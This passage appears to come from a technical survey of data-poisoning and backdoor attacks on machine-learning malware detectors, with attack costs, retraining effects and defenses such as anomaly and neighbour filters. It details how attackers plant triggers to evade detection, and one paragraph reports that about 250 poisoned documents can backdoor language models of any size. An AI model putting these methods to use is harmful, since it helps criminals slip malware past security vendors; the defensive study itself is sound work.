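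The researchers tested this on EMBER with 23,400 malicious files from 234 families, one at a time, raising the number of planted files until detection fell to the target level. To halve the detection rate, they had to plant an average of 4.1% of the training set for LightGBM and 3.7% for a neural network. To reduce it to zero, they had to plant 8.7% and 7.5%, or about 52,000 and 45,000 files. Overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in both cases. In a test with real files, several copies of the WannaCry ransomware with the added sections got past a model whose training set contained 8% planted files.

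Shapira and colleagues used a different method, which set feature values freely, to try to protect whole malware families from detection. When planted files made up 1% of the training set, LightGBM's detection of a family fell from 95% to 47%, but its overall accuracy also fell, from 98% to 95%. At 8%, overall accuracy fell to 88%, a drop any vendor would notice.

Planting 45,000 files to hide one program is not worth the effort for an ordinary criminal, who can usually repackage the program instead. Shapira and colleagues estimate that a fully successful attack on a real vendor would take a few million files. They suggest that a large organisation or a state could upload these through a network of hijacked computers, or slip the trigger into a popular open-source library so that other developers would unknowingly include it in their programs. An attacker using a library could not choose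 which harmless files have the trigger. The attack still worked with randomly chosen files, though less well.

### Networks that read raw bytes

Some neural networks take a program's raw bytes as input and learn their own features. In 2023, researchers at the Politecnico di Milano and the telecoms company TIM found that these models were harder to attack than models that use a vendor's feature list, at least with simple triggers, even though the attacker doesn't have to guess what is on the list.

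In *Lookin' Out My Backdoor! Investigating Backdooring Attacks Against DL-driven Malware Detectors*, D'Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues trained two published networks, MalConv and AvastNet, on 500,000 files. They then simulated a vendor's update by continuing the training on about 64,000 newer files. They added a trigger, a random sequence of bytes, to the end of some of the harmless files in the update.

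MalConv hardly learned the trigger. At most 8.5% of triggered malware got through, with a 2,000-byte trigger and 30% of the data planted. MalConv missed 4% of the test malware after the update even without an attack, so the attack added less than five percentage points. AvastNet was more vulnerable. Up to 39% of triggered malware got through with 5% planted files and the long trigger, but the figure varied between 12% and 34% at higher levels of poisoning, with no clear trend.

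The same networks learned short triggers easily when the attacker could also choose the labels. When he added 175 bytes to malware and relabelled it as benign, about 90% of triggered malware evaded both networks. Harmless files with correct labels did little to make the networks rely on the trigger. D'Onghia and colleagues suggest that the networks' pooling layers, which keep only the strongest signals from each part of a file, filtered out the trigger. The log loss may also help explain the result, since a harmless file that the model already recognises produces almost no correction.

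The researchers then designed a trigger that the pooling layers would not remove. They chose a pattern in the features that MalConv computes internally and searched for bytes that would produce it, so different files can have the same trigger but contain different bytes. They also used harmless files that the current model wrongly flagged, assuming the vendor would correct the labels before training. An attacker with full access to the model needed only 32 planted files in a training set of 32,000 to get all 4,000 triggered test files past the model. Without wrongly flagged files, the attack needed slightly more planted files to reach the same 100% success rate.

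An attacker would need a leak or successful reverse engineering to get full access to a vendor's model. Without the model's internal parameters, the attacker had to train a substitute. The success rate then fell to 38% with a fifth of the original training data and 3% planted files, and to 32% with none of the original data and 9% planted files.

It is unclear how many files these percentages represent. D'Onghia and colleagues give 15,000 and 45,000, calculated from the original 500,000 files. But the update contains fewer than 45,000 harmless files. If the percentages refer to 32,000 files, as in the attack with full access, the numbers would be about 1,000 and 2,900.

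The study is good evidence that a random pattern in correctly labelled files is not enough to create a backdoor in every kind of model. It is weaker evidence that raw-byte networks are safe, because a better-designed trigger worked on MalConv. *RAMP* (2026) describes another attack on such networks, in which the attacker alters each harmless file before adding the trigger, until the current model is less confident that the file is benign. The model then has to rely more on the trigger to label the file correctly.

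### Share or number?

The experiments used training sets far smaller than a vendor's. The table shows how many files the same shares would be in a training set of 100 million.

| Attack | Triggered malware missed | Planted files | Share | Same share of 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severi and colleagues, any eight features | 97% | 6,000 | 1% | 1 million |
| Severi and colleagues, weakest attacker | About 40% | 24,000 | 4% | 4 million |
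| Yang, Chen and colleagues, one family | 74–98% | About 100 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| Shapira and colleagues, one file, neural network | 100% | 45,000 | 7.5% | 7.5 million |
| D'Onghia and colleagues, full access to the model | 100% | 32 | 0.1% | 100,000 |

If success depends on the share of training files that are planted, only attackers with great resources could carry out most of these attacks. If it depends on the absolute number, 6,000 files would be enough whatever the size of the training set, and a patient attacker could submit them without attracting much attention. Planted files make up a larger share of the data if the vendor updates an existing model with recent files only.

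Research on language models suggests that planting a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the training data. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (fragments of words). About 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor in models of every size, although their share of the largest training set was about 40 times smaller than their share of the smallest. The researchers found the same pattern when they planted the documents during fine-tuning, a later stage of training on a smaller set of examples.

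Souly and colleagues tested language models, not malware classifiers. An attacker who plants a document in a language model's training data can write both the trigger and the response he wants the model to learn. A clean-label attacker cannot label a malicious file benign, so he can only plant harmless files that contain the trigger and hope that the classifier will also treat malware with the trigger as benign. Simple triggers failed on MalConv, which shows that this may not happen even when the attacker plants many files.

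For malware classifiers, the answer probably depends on how common the trigger is. Suppose again that a file's score is the share of malicious labels among training files with the same pattern. Let *N* be the number of malicious training files, *r* the share of them that have the pattern by chance, *b* the number of genuine harmless files with the pattern and *m* the number of planted ones. Malware with the trigger stays below the alarm threshold θ when

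*rN* / (*rN* + *b* + *m*) < θ, or *m* > *rN* × (1 − θ) / θ − *b*.

If *r* = 1 in 10,000, θ = 50% and, for simplicity, *b* = 0, then 30 of 300,000 malicious training files have the pattern, and the attacker needs to plant 31 files. With 50 million malicious files, 5,000 have the pattern and the attacker needs to plant 5,001. The required number grows with the training set, so the planted files' share of the set matters more than their number. But if no genuine malware has the pattern, *r* is zero and a handful of planted files is enough in a training set of any size. The absolute number matters more when triggers are rare, though rare triggers are also easier to find.

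The formula implies that a vendor that sets a high alarm threshold makes it harder for an attacker to get a harmless program flagged but easier to plant a backdoor, because the malware's score doesn't have to fall as far. At a threshold of 90%, the attacker in the smaller example needs only four planted files.

These numbers are far too low for a real classifier, which also considers the other features that make the file look malicious and has limited room for rare patterns. The LightGBM model in the EMBER experiment had 100 trees with at most 31 end points each, or 3,100 in total. At each step, the algorithm chooses the split that reduces the error most. Splitting on a pattern found in 6,000 of 600,000 files can reduce the error enough to be chosen, but the same 6,000 files among 100 million might not be enough unless the vendor also uses a much larger model. This is a reason to expect the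 share of training files containing the pattern to matter, even for a rare trigger.

The published attacks don't show whether a backdoor's success depends on the share of poisoned files or their number, because both rose together in each attack. A direct test would plant the same 6,000 files in clean training sets of 600,000, 6 million and 60 million files and measure how much malware carrying the trigger each model missed. The test would have to vary model size separately, since a vendor with more data is likely to train a larger model.

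## How repeated retraining lets an attacker build influence

Most of the backdoor experiments trained a model once on a fixed collection of files, but a vendor retrains on a stream of new ones. This helps attackers because their files can make up a far larger share of an update than of the vendor's whole archive, and because each model can influence what the next one learns.

### A small injection in a recent batch

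In a hypothetical archive of 100 million training files, 6,000 files planted by an attacker make up 0.006%. If the vendor instead updates its model with a recent batch of 300,000 files, the same 6,000 make up 2%, over 300 times as much. The difference matters because in the EMBER experiment by Severi and colleagues, 1% was enough for an attacker who could set any feature.

The attacker's gain depends on how the vendor chooses files for the batch. If the vendor draws 300,000 files at random from a month's 30 million new ones, it will select only about 60 of the attacker's 6,000 planted files, or 0.02% of the batch. To get 6,000 into the batch, the attacker would have to submit about 600,000. He gets the full benefit only if the vendor keeps nearly everything from a source he can fill with his own files, or selects files by a rule that his files satisfy.

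Vendors have good reason to favour recent files when retraining, because doing so corrects for concept drift. But repeated updates also give attackers feedback. An attacker with a copy of the product can scan a test file after each update and decide whether to plant more poisoned files.

### How fast planted points move a running average

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how much an attacker gains when a model forgets old data. They studied a detector much simpler than a malware classifier. It computes the average **c** of its training points and flags any new point **x** that lies too far away:

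‖**x** − **c**‖ > *r*.

The radius *r* stays fixed, but the detector updates the average to include each point it accepts. The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious point outside the radius, so he drags the average towards that point.

The attacker gains the most by placing each planted point exactly *r* from the current average, in the direction of his target, because the detector would reject a point farther out and a closer one would shift the average less.

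If the detector keeps all its data and starts with *n* points, the first planted point is one of *n* + 1 and moves the average by 1/(*n* + 1) radii. The second moves it by 1/(*n* + 2), and so on. After *i* planted points the total shift is

*D* = 1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *i*) ≈ ln(1 + *i*/*n*).

Each planted point counts for less than the one before, because the archive keeps growing. If the detector keeps a window of *n* points, every planted point has the same weight, 1/*n*, and the shift is

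*D* = *i*/*n*.

To move the average by *D* radii, the attacker therefore needs *n*(e^*D* − 1) points in the first case and *nD* in the second. With *n* = 10,000:

| Shift | Points needed, all data kept | Points needed, window of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 1,972 | 1,800 |
| 1 radius | 17,183 | 10,000 |
| 5 radii | 1.47 million | 50,000 |

Keeping old data makes a distant target much harder for the attacker to reach, but a near one only slightly harder. Keeping all of it multiplies the number of points the attacker needs by 29 for a shift of five radii, but adds only a tenth for a shift of 0.18 radii.

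The window result applies to a detector that removes the equivalent of one point located at the current average at each step. If it removes a random point instead, the result holds on average. A vendor would more likely drop its oldest data. Kloft and Laskov treat that rule as essentially equivalent, but under the same assumptions it is worse for the defender, because the first points removed are legitimate ones that kept the average near its starting position. After 10,000 planted points, the average has moved e − 1, or about 1.7 radii, and moving it five radii takes only about 27,000 points.

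These results assume a strong attacker. He knows the algorithm, the data and the exact position of the average at every step. He can create a point with any feature values, and he supplies every new point.

### When the attacker controls only part of the stream

Honest data change the result completely. Let ν be the attacker's share of new points, and suppose that the honest ones are scattered around the original average. A planted point pushes the average forward by 1/*n* radii. An honest point pulls it back by *D*/*n* on average, so the pull grows with the distance. The expected shift stops growing when the two balance:

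ν = (1 − ν) × *D*, so *D* = ν/(1 − ν).

An attacker who supplies 5% of the points cannot expect to move the average by more than 0.053 radii, however long he continues. To move it by five radii, he would have to supply 83% of the points.

This limit assumes that the detector accepts every honest point, even after the average has moved. In practice it would start to reject honest points on the far side, which would weaken the pull and let the attacker move faster. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard. If the false positive rate exceeds a limit α, the system restores an earlier safe state and temporarily stops updating. The bound then becomes

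*D* ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

With ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, it is 0.058 radii, only slightly above the earlier limit.

They tested the theory on 2,950 real web requests and 20 types of attack on web servers. An attacker with full control of the stream succeeded after replacing at most 35% of a window of 250 requests. With partial control, the attacker needed 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. For one attack with a calculated threshold of 15.2%, a simulated attacker failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

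The attacks needed so little traffic because they lay close to the detector's boundary, between 0.06 and 0.18 radii outside it. Even so, 5.5% is a large share for an outsider to supply. On a malware feed that receives a million new files a day, it would be 55,000 files. The attacker would need fewer if the vendor collected some kinds of file from only a few sources.

These figures do not apply directly to malware classifiers, which do not simply compare files with one average. An ensemble of decision trees can learn a rare pattern without changing anything else. The calculation is more relevant to drift detectors, some of which measure distances from an average.

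The attack on the centroid is gradual because each planted point has to look acceptable to the current model. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues had described a similar method in 2009 in *ANTIDOTE*, a study of detectors that learn a large network's normal traffic. In their "boiling frog" attack, the attacker adds a little extra traffic in one training period and more in each later one. Each retrained model treats the previous period's traffic as normal, so an increase that would have stood out at the start no longer does.

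### When a model labels its own training data

A vendor that cannot wait for reliable labels can train its model on pseudo-labels, which are the model's own predictions. This reduces the harm from label delay in some conditions, but it can also reinforce the model's mistakes even without an attacker, a problem that researchers call self-poisoning.

Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025), in *ADAPT*, designed a system to limit the problem. It starts with a classifier trained on files with reliable labels, then repeats the same steps each month:

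1. The current model scores the month's unlabelled files. If it is confident enough about a file, the file receives the predicted label. The rest stay out of training.
2. The system makes altered copies of the training examples by replacing some feature values with values from other files of the same class. After the initial training, it keeps a copy only if the model still gives it the original label.
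3. It blends pairs of examples, including their labels, to make the model less overconfident.
4. It retrains the model on all of this together with the original labelled files.

The required confidence differs between the two classes, because malware drifts more and models are less sure about it. On one collection of Android apps, the best starting thresholds for an ensemble of decision trees were 97% for benign files and 70% for malicious ones. Each month the system moves each threshold towards the model's average confidence in that class:

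new threshold = λ × average confidence + (1 − λ) × starting threshold,

where λ is a setting between 0 and 1.

The method worked well on files that nobody had tampered with. On Android apps from July 2020 to December 2021, it raised the decision trees' average F1 from 0.449 to 0.571, compared with 0.683 for a model retrained on true labels. But self-training can also go badly wrong. On EMBER, two older systems wrongly flagged an average of 91.8% and 24.9% of harmless files, compared with between 3.5% and 5.7% for models that never updated. Both older systems learned from the stream without revisiting their original training data. Neither had settings tuned for EMBER, though, and Alam and colleagues think that sensitivity to the thresholds was partly to blame.

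ADAPT makes such mistakes too, though on a smaller scale. It labeled harmless apps as malicious far more often than it labeled malicious apps as harmless, as expected from the lower threshold, and did so more often after about four years without new reliable labels. On a dataset covering 2012 to 2018, the decision trees' false positive rate rose from 0.97% to 2.26% with ADAPT.

An attacker could try to exploit the same process by altering a malicious program until the model labels it benign with 98% confidence. The program would then pass the 97% threshold and enter the next training set with the wrong label. The retrained model may label slightly different versions benign with more confidence, so the attacker could release one a little closer to his original malware. This would be a boiling-frog attack in which the false labels come from the model itself. Alam and colleagues did not test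 such an attack, but they acknowledge that poisoning could reinforce wrong predictions and that "defending against targeted adversarial poisoning remains an open challenge".

Lowering the threshold itself would be much harder. Suppose the model's average confidence in files it classifies as benign is 98%, and an attacker submits files that it classifies as benign with only 60% confidence. To bring the average down to 90%, the attacker's files would have to make up 21% of all the files the model classified as benign that month.

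The original labelled files also limit the damage, provided there are enough of them. In the 2020–2021 test, the model had 23,636 labelled apps and received only about 1,160 new ones a month. On EMBER, the labelled set and a typical month's new files were about the same size. A labelled collection that is small compared with a vendor's incoming files limits the damage much less.

### Matching files instead of labelling them

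*SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) avoids explicit pseudo-labels. It matches each unlabelled file to a similar labelled one and trains the model to treat the two alike. It measures similarity using the model's internal representation of each file, a list of numbers computed from the file's features, and leaves out files with no sufficiently close match.

For a matched pair, the training loss is

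loss = −ln(*p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₀*q*₀),

where *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the model's probabilities that the labelled file is malicious and benign, and *q*₁ and *q*₀ are the same for the unlabelled file. If the model considers the labelled file 95% likely to be benign and the unlabelled one 60%, the loss is 0.53. Raising the second figure to 95% reduces the loss to 0.10. A match with a benign file therefore works much like a mild pseudo-label, and a wrong match can teach the model the same kind of error.

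Amalapuram and colleagues trained the system on the first five months of BODMAS with labels for 20% of the files, then tested it on malware from the next seven months, with analysts labelling a small number of new files. Its average area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects both missed malware and false alarms across all alarm thresholds, was 0.810. A rival method with the same share of labels scored 0.613. They assumed the attacker does not know the data or the algorithm, and they did not test poisoning.

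The system also stores labelled files and trains on them again in later months, so that the model does not forget old malware. Amalapuram and colleagues found that this amplifies the effect of wrong labels, because the model is trained on the same mistakes repeatedly. They therefore tried waiting one, three or eleven months before adding new files to the store, by which time other companies' verdicts may have stopped changing. Waiting would not help against clean-label poisoning, since those labels are correct from the start.

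### What reaches the analysts

Choosing carefully which files analysts label can improve a classifier more than adding automatic labels. When Alam and colleagues had analysts label the 50 files a month with the least certain decision-tree predictions, F1 on the 2020–2021 apps reached 0.813, compared with 0.625 when the 50 files were chosen at random. Adding ADAPT's pseudo-labels raised the 0.813 only to 0.817.

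An attacker may be able to predict which files the vendor will choose for retraining. If the vendor adds its most unusual files to the training set, 6,000 strange-looking planted files could all be added, whereas a random sample would include about 60 of them. The attacker could also waste the analysts' time. If they inspect 500 files a month, 500 odd but harmless programs could crowd out real malware.

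Unusual files are not always the most useful to label. Amalapuram and colleagues first tried sending analysts the files furthest from the labelled examples. Most were harmless, and the classifier became biased and did worse on new data. Sending the closest files worked better, so they split the analysts' budget between files close to known benign examples and files close to known malware. This would make it harder for an attacker to draw analysts' attention with strange files, but the attacker could respond by planting files that closely resemble known ones.

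Customer reports can create another loop, because the product's decisions determine which errors customers see. A customer whose payroll program is quarantined will complain, and the vendor can correct the label, but a customer may never notice that the product missed a program that steals passwords. If the vendor treated a lack of complaints as evidence that a file was harmless, it would label the malware it missed as benign in its training data. An attacker could also submit false complaints, as the spammers did with Gmail.

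### Why more planted files can help the defender

A vendor may use a drift detector to decide which files analysts should inspect. Malware that fools the classifier can still be caught if the detector flags it as unusual. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested attacks on the classifier and the detector together.

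They used two detectors. CADE trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses a file's features into a short code and then tries to reconstruct them from it. A second training goal keeps files of the same class close together and the two classes apart. CADE then calculates a score for each class:

anomaly score = |*d* − *m*| / (*b* × *m*),

where *d* is the file's distance from the average code of the class, *m* is the median distance for that class's training files and *b* is a constant. A file counts as unusual only if its score is high for both classes, so CADE ranks files by the lower of the two scores.

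The other detector, Transcendent, compares how typical a file is of its predicted class with how typical it is of the other class. In these experiments, it measured typicality by the file's distance from the boundary between the classes. A file far from every known benign file can still score as typical of the benign class if it is well inside the benign side of the boundary.

The BODMAS training set contained 17,565 benign and 4,741 malicious files first seen up to September 2019, and the vendor looked for unusual files among the 6,212 that appeared in November. The AndroZoo training set contained 40,947 benign and 4,542 malicious Android apps from 2019, and the vendor looked for unusual apps among 4,103 from February 2020. The classifier was a small neural network. In most tests, analysts inspected the 500 most unusual files and blocked any malware they found. An attack succeeded only if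 the classifier labelled the malware benign and its drift score did not place it among the files inspected.

The attacker trained substitute models on the tenth of the training files he knew. He designed a trigger on a substitute and added it to harmless files, which entered the new training set with correct labels. He could only increase feature values. On BODMAS he could change only 17 of the 2,381 features, and on AndroZoo he could switch on up to 500 of the 16,978. The vendor then retrained both the classifier and the drift detector.

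Against the classifier alone, 100 planted files were enough on BODMAS for all of the malware with the largest trigger to get past. Most of that malware could also get past a clean classifier, so poisoning accounted for only part of the attack's apparent success. The table shows the percentage of malware that the classifier labelled benign when the attacker designed the trigger on a substitute classifier.

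| Trigger | No planted files | With planted files |
|---|---|---|
| BODMAS, smallest | 77.7 | 85.5 (1,000 files) |
| BODMAS, largest | 100 | 100 (1,000 files) |
| AndroZoo, 50 features | 72.1 | 87.8 (4,000 files) |
| AndroZoo, 500 features | 98.9 | 99.98 (4,000 files) |

Poisoning added 8 to 16 percentage points for the small triggers and almost nothing for the large ones, so the large triggers were closer to evasion than to a backdoor by the definition Severi and colleagues used.

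When the drift detector was taken into account, the attack's overall success with the large triggers could fall as the number of planted files rose. This happened both with CADE and with Transcendent when it used the same kind of autoencoder. The fall was clearest when the code was short or the data came from AndroZoo. In one Android test, Yang, Lie and Papernot reduced the number of inspected files to 200 to make the pattern easier to see.

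They attribute the fall to a conflict between the autoencoder's two training objectives. It has to place the planted files near the benign average to keep the classes apart, since the files are labeled benign, but it also has to give each file a different code to reconstruct it accurately. There is little room near the average, so as planted files accumulate, the autoencoder moves files with the trigger further out. The attacker's malware has the same trigger and moves out too, so it looks more unusual and is more likely to reach an analyst.

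Measured distances support this explanation in some of the tests. The next table gives the average distance of the triggered malware from the benign average, first with the fewest planted files (100 for BODMAS and 500 for AndroZoo) and then with the most (1,000 and 4,000). Distances can be compared within a row but not between codes of different lengths.

| Data and length of code | Trigger designed on a classifier | On a large autoencoder | On a small autoencoder |
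|---|---|---|---|
| BODMAS, 8 numbers | 1.77 → 1.67 | 1.05 → 1.78 | 1.15 → 2.33 |
| BODMAS, 128 numbers | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.23 → 0.15 | 0.63 → 0.59 |
| AndroZoo, 8 numbers | 1.03 → 0.87 | 1.97 → 2.18 | 1.88 → 1.98 |
| AndroZoo, 128 numbers | 0.79 → 0.89 | 1.72 → 2.35 | 1.72 → 2.39 |

The malware moved outwards mainly when the attacker designed the trigger on an autoencoder. Such a trigger points straight at the benign average, where there is the least room. With a trigger designed on a classifier, the distance changed little or fell, apart from a modest rise in the last row. On BODMAS with the longer code, the distance fell for every trigger. An attacker who knows this could therefore plant fewer files or design the trigger differently.

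The experiment also let the vendor inspect a generous share of new files. Five hundred files were 8% of the month's files on BODMAS and 12% on AndroZoo. For a vendor receiving a million new files a day, inspecting 8% would take 1,000 analysts, each handling 80 files a day. A vendor that inspected a much smaller share would miss more of the moderately unusual malware. On the other hand, every file added at retraining was planted, so the study does not show how the crowding would change if files from other sources were also added to the same space.

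### Does retraining flush the poison out?

If a vendor trains only on recent data, planted files eventually drop out of the training set. With monthly retraining on the last three months of data, each file is included in only three retrainings. A vendor could conclude that frequent retraining repairs the damage by itself.

The centroid calculation partly supports this. Suppose an attacker moves the average by one radius and then stops. If the detector uses a window of *n* points, about e^(−*m*/*n*) of the shift remains after *m* honest points. With a window of 10,000, that is 37% after 10,000 honest points and 5% after 30,000. If the detector keeps all its data, 73% remains after 10,000 honest points. Discarding old data therefore makes this attack easier to carry out but also quicker to undo.

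The calculation assumes that the detector accepts the honest points. Once the average has moved by more than one radius, the detector rejects even a point at the original average, so it may never train on the data that would correct it. A vendor needs a check outside the model that detects this, such as the limit on false positives that Kloft and Laskov propose.

The planted files' effect can also outlast the files, even when the model is retrained from scratch, if the previous model supplies the new labels. ADAPT retrains its decision trees from scratch each month on the original labelled files and the current month's pseudo-labelled ones. A file planted in March is gone from the training set in April, but the March model supplies April's pseudo-labels. If the March model learned to treat a trigger as benign, it may label new malware containing that trigger as benign and so pass the same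 mistake to the April model.

Continuing to train an existing model is less thorough still, because training starts from the old parameters. Honest files correct a general shift, since many of them contradict it. They do less against a backdoor with a rare trigger, because few if any of them contain the trigger. Later training might still weaken the backdoor by changing other parameters. Neither Alam and colleagues nor Yang, Lie and Papernot measured how long a backdoor lasts after the attacker stops. Stores of old files, like the one in SEED, can also preserve a backdoor, because planted files with correct labels look like good examples to keep.

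The attacker may also keep planting files. To maintain a 2% share of a fresh 300,000-file batch each month, he has to plant about 6,000 files a month, or 72,000 a year. A 2% share of a 100-million-file archive would take about two million files, or nearly 28 years of planting at that rate. A vendor that relies on old files leaving the training window is assuming that the attacker will stop within months.

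A backdoor also does not have to last long, because criminals can prepare ransomware in advance and release it as soon as the poisoned model reaches customers. If 200 malicious files get past the model until the next monthly retraining removes the backdoor, the exposure is about 6,000 file-days. Weekly retraining reduces this to 1,400, but the vendor then takes in new data 52 times a year instead of 12.

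## What checks on training data catch, and what they cost

A vendor needs to check its training data however often it retrains. It can check files as they arrive, filter them before training, change the way it trains, or repair the finished model. Each option means giving up time, data or accuracy, and a vendor retraining to catch new malware can spare little of any of them.

### Proof of where a file came from

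Lan and colleagues suggest using lists of original signatures to protect legitimate apps. Because an altered copy of a program lacks the developer's valid digital signature, a vendor could also use these lists to keep altered copies out of its training set.

A vendor cannot require every training file to have a trustworthy origin, because malware rarely has one. But it could require one only for the files it trains on as benign. Clean-label backdoors enter through those files, and the rule would not delay training on malware that is already labeled correctly.

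An attacker can get around a rule that only signed programs may be used as harmless training examples by writing a harmless program and signing it himself. Severi and colleagues note that an advanced attacker may write his own software anyway, because it can match the trigger values better than other people's programs. The rule would also exclude a lot of legitimate software, such as unsigned tools that a company writes for its own staff. Checking a signature takes a fraction of a second, so the main drawback is a less varied training set, which leads to more false positives.

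A vendor can ask partner companies to attest to the origin of the files they share, as Microsoft did after the attacks of 2013. The vendor then depends on the partners' own checks.

### Limits on each source

A vendor can also limit how much any one submitter influences the model. Suppose *n* files from one source have a combined weight of √*n* in training. An attacker who submits 6,000 planted files from one account then has the influence of about 77 files. If he spreads them evenly over 600 accounts, their combined weight is 600 × √10, or about 1,900. If he uses 6,000 accounts, it is 6,000, the same as with no limit. The limit therefore works only if the vendor can tell when many accounts belong to the same person.

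Limiting each source's influence on the training data also reduces the influence of honest sources. If one company discovers a new malware family and uploads 400 samples, the limit might make them count as only 20. The vendor can apply the limit immediately, but its classifier may need more samples, and so more time, to learn the family.

### A second opinion on labels

A sandbox could often expose a spoofed label, because the altered app still behaves like the original, but running every file is slow. Severi and colleagues gave each file up to 120 seconds in their sandbox. If every file took the full time, a batch of 300,000 would need 10,000 hours of sandbox time, or just over four days for a vendor with 100 sandboxes.

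Analysts could check a random sample instead. If they check a share *s* of the labels, the chance that they find at least one of *m* mislabelled files is

1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*.

Checking 1% of the batch gives a 63% chance of finding at least one of 100 planted files, but a 5% chance if the attacker planted only five. This check would take one analyst about 38 working days at 80 files a day.

Lan and colleagues consider it practically infeasible to verify every label by hand. They suggest looking for files with nearly identical features but conflicting labels. This would expose the altered copies of TikTok in their experiment, provided the vendor also had the genuine app labeled as benign.

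None of these checks stops clean-label poisoning, where the labels are already correct.

### Filters that look for unusual files

Once a batch is complete, the vendor can search it for suspicious patterns. Severi and colleagues tested three filters against their own backdoor attack:

- An isolation forest cuts the data at random values of random features until each file is alone. A file that needs few cuts is unusual, and the filter removes it.
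- Spectral signatures find the direction along which the harmless files vary most. The filter removes the 15% of files with the highest scores in that direction.
- HDBSCAN is a clustering method that looks for dense groups, since files that share a trigger may form one. The filter then removes files with a probability that depends on how distinct their group is.

The attacker had planted 6,000 files in EMBER, using only the 17 features he could change in a real program. The table gives the results for the decision trees. Percentages of harmless files are out of the 300,000 in EMBER's training set.

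| Trigger | Filter | Planted files removed | Genuine harmless files removed | Triggered malware detected, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest values | Isolation forest | 100% | 3.7% | 59% → 99% |
| Rarest values | Spectral signatures | 16% | 15% | 59% → 71% |
| Rarest values | HDBSCAN | 64% | 34% | 59% → 74% |
| Combination from real software | Isolation forest | 3.4% | 3.0% | 83% → 84% |
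| Combination from real software | Spectral signatures | 5.5% | 15% | 83% → 79% |
| Combination from real software | HDBSCAN | 27% | 38% | 83% → 84% |

A filter that removed files at random would take equal shares of planted and genuine ones. By that standard, spectral signatures were nearly useless against the rarest values, and no filter did noticeably better than chance against the combination from real software. The isolation forest was excellent against rare values. It also found all 6,000 planted files when the trigger used common, neutral values, but it removed about 11,000 genuine harmless files with them. An analyst who wanted to rescue the genuine files would have to review more than 17,000 files, which would take about 215 days of work.

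The changes in detection are less reliable than the counts of removed files. For the neural network, HDBSCAN removed half of the files planted with the rarest values, yet detection of triggered malware fell from 41% to 35%.

The isolation forest's success also depended on limiting the features it examined. Severi and colleagues assumed that the defender knew the attacker would target influential features, so they gave the filters only the 32 most important ones. With all the features, the isolation forest found about 1% of the planted Windows files, 12.5% of the planted PDFs and none of the planted Android apps.

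*Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* repeats the isolation forest test with a fifth of EMBER's labelled training files from 2018. The attacker again used 17 features and planted files amounting to 1% of the training set, this time choosing harmless files that resembled malware. The success rates must come from models trained without the filter, because it would have removed nearly all the files in the first two rows.

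| Trigger values | Triggered malware that evaded the model | Planted files found by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Rarest | 97.9% | 100% |
| Common, neutral | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| 95th percentile of each feature | 93.7% | 6.3% |
| Combination from real software | 86.9% | 0% |

An attacker who expects an isolation forest can therefore avoid it, but the attack's success rate falls by 11 percentage points. Setting each feature to a high but not extreme value works nearly as well and takes little skill. When the attacker used randomly chosen harmless files, though, the combination from real software succeeded only 47% of the time. On newer Windows files from 2024, it succeeded 7% of the time. These figures are averages of three runs, and the experiment changed feature values directly instead of altering real programs.

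### Comparing a file with its neighbours

Mislabelled files require a different filter. Deep k-NN, which Lan and colleagues tested, compares each file's label with the labels of the *k* training files that have the most similar features. If they disagree, the filter treats the file as mislabelled.

The next table shows results at a threshold that allows 0.1% false positives. The middle columns give the percentage of malware detected when nobody had poisoned the data. The last columns give the percentage of runs in which the model flagged TikTok after the attacker had planted 100 variants of it.

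| Features and model | Detection, no filter | Detection, *k* = 3 | Detection, *k* = 11 | TikTok flagged, no filter | TikTok flagged, *k* = 3 | TikTok flagged, *k* = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear model | 57.0 | 62.9 | 60.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drebin, decision trees | 88.2 | 85.3 | 72.6 | 80 | 30 | 0 |
| Drebin, neural network | 51.9 | 58.8 | 57.0 | 30 | 60 | 80 |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 58.9 | 35.3 | 12.1 | 100 | 70 | 0 |
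| MalScan, random forest | 66.8 | 18.5 | 14.3 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

For the random forests, the filter protected TikTok only by making the classifier nearly useless. The decision trees lost almost 16 percentage points of detection at *k* = 11, far more than they lost when the attacker mislabelled 1% of the training set. The filter made the attack on TikTok more successful against the neural network. With 1% false positives allowed and *k* = 11, the linear model still flagged TikTok in 90% of runs, and the other four models flagged it in every run.

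Lan and colleagues attribute the failure to the planted files being close to one another. The nearest neighbours of each malicious-labelled copy of TikTok are other copies with the same label, so its label looks right. If the filter follows the majority of neighbours, an attacker needs only three copies to defeat it at *k* = 3 and seven at *k* = 11. The filter would then treat the genuine app as mislabelled and might delete it.

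The filter is better suited to scattered errors, but its effect on them varied by classifier. When the attacker mislabelled 10% of the harmless apps at random, filtering with *k* = 11 raised the neural network's detection rate by 20% and lowered the decision trees' by 20%.

### Why new malware looks like an attack

An isolation forest removes files with unusual feature values, which the first samples of a new malware family often have. A neighbour filter removes files whose labels differ from those of their neighbours. A new Trojan built from a harmless game may have only harmless games as neighbours, so the filter would discard it even if it was correctly labelled. Losing such files probably explains part of the fall in detection on clean data. Lan and colleagues suggest more generally that filtering shifted the distribution of the training data.

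Suppose a batch contains 1,500 samples of a new family and 100 planted files with false malicious labels. A strict filter catches 90 of the planted files but also removes 900 of the new samples, leaving the vendor with only 600 examples of the family it retrained to detect. If the vendor relaxes the filter until most of the new samples pass, many of the planted files may pass too.

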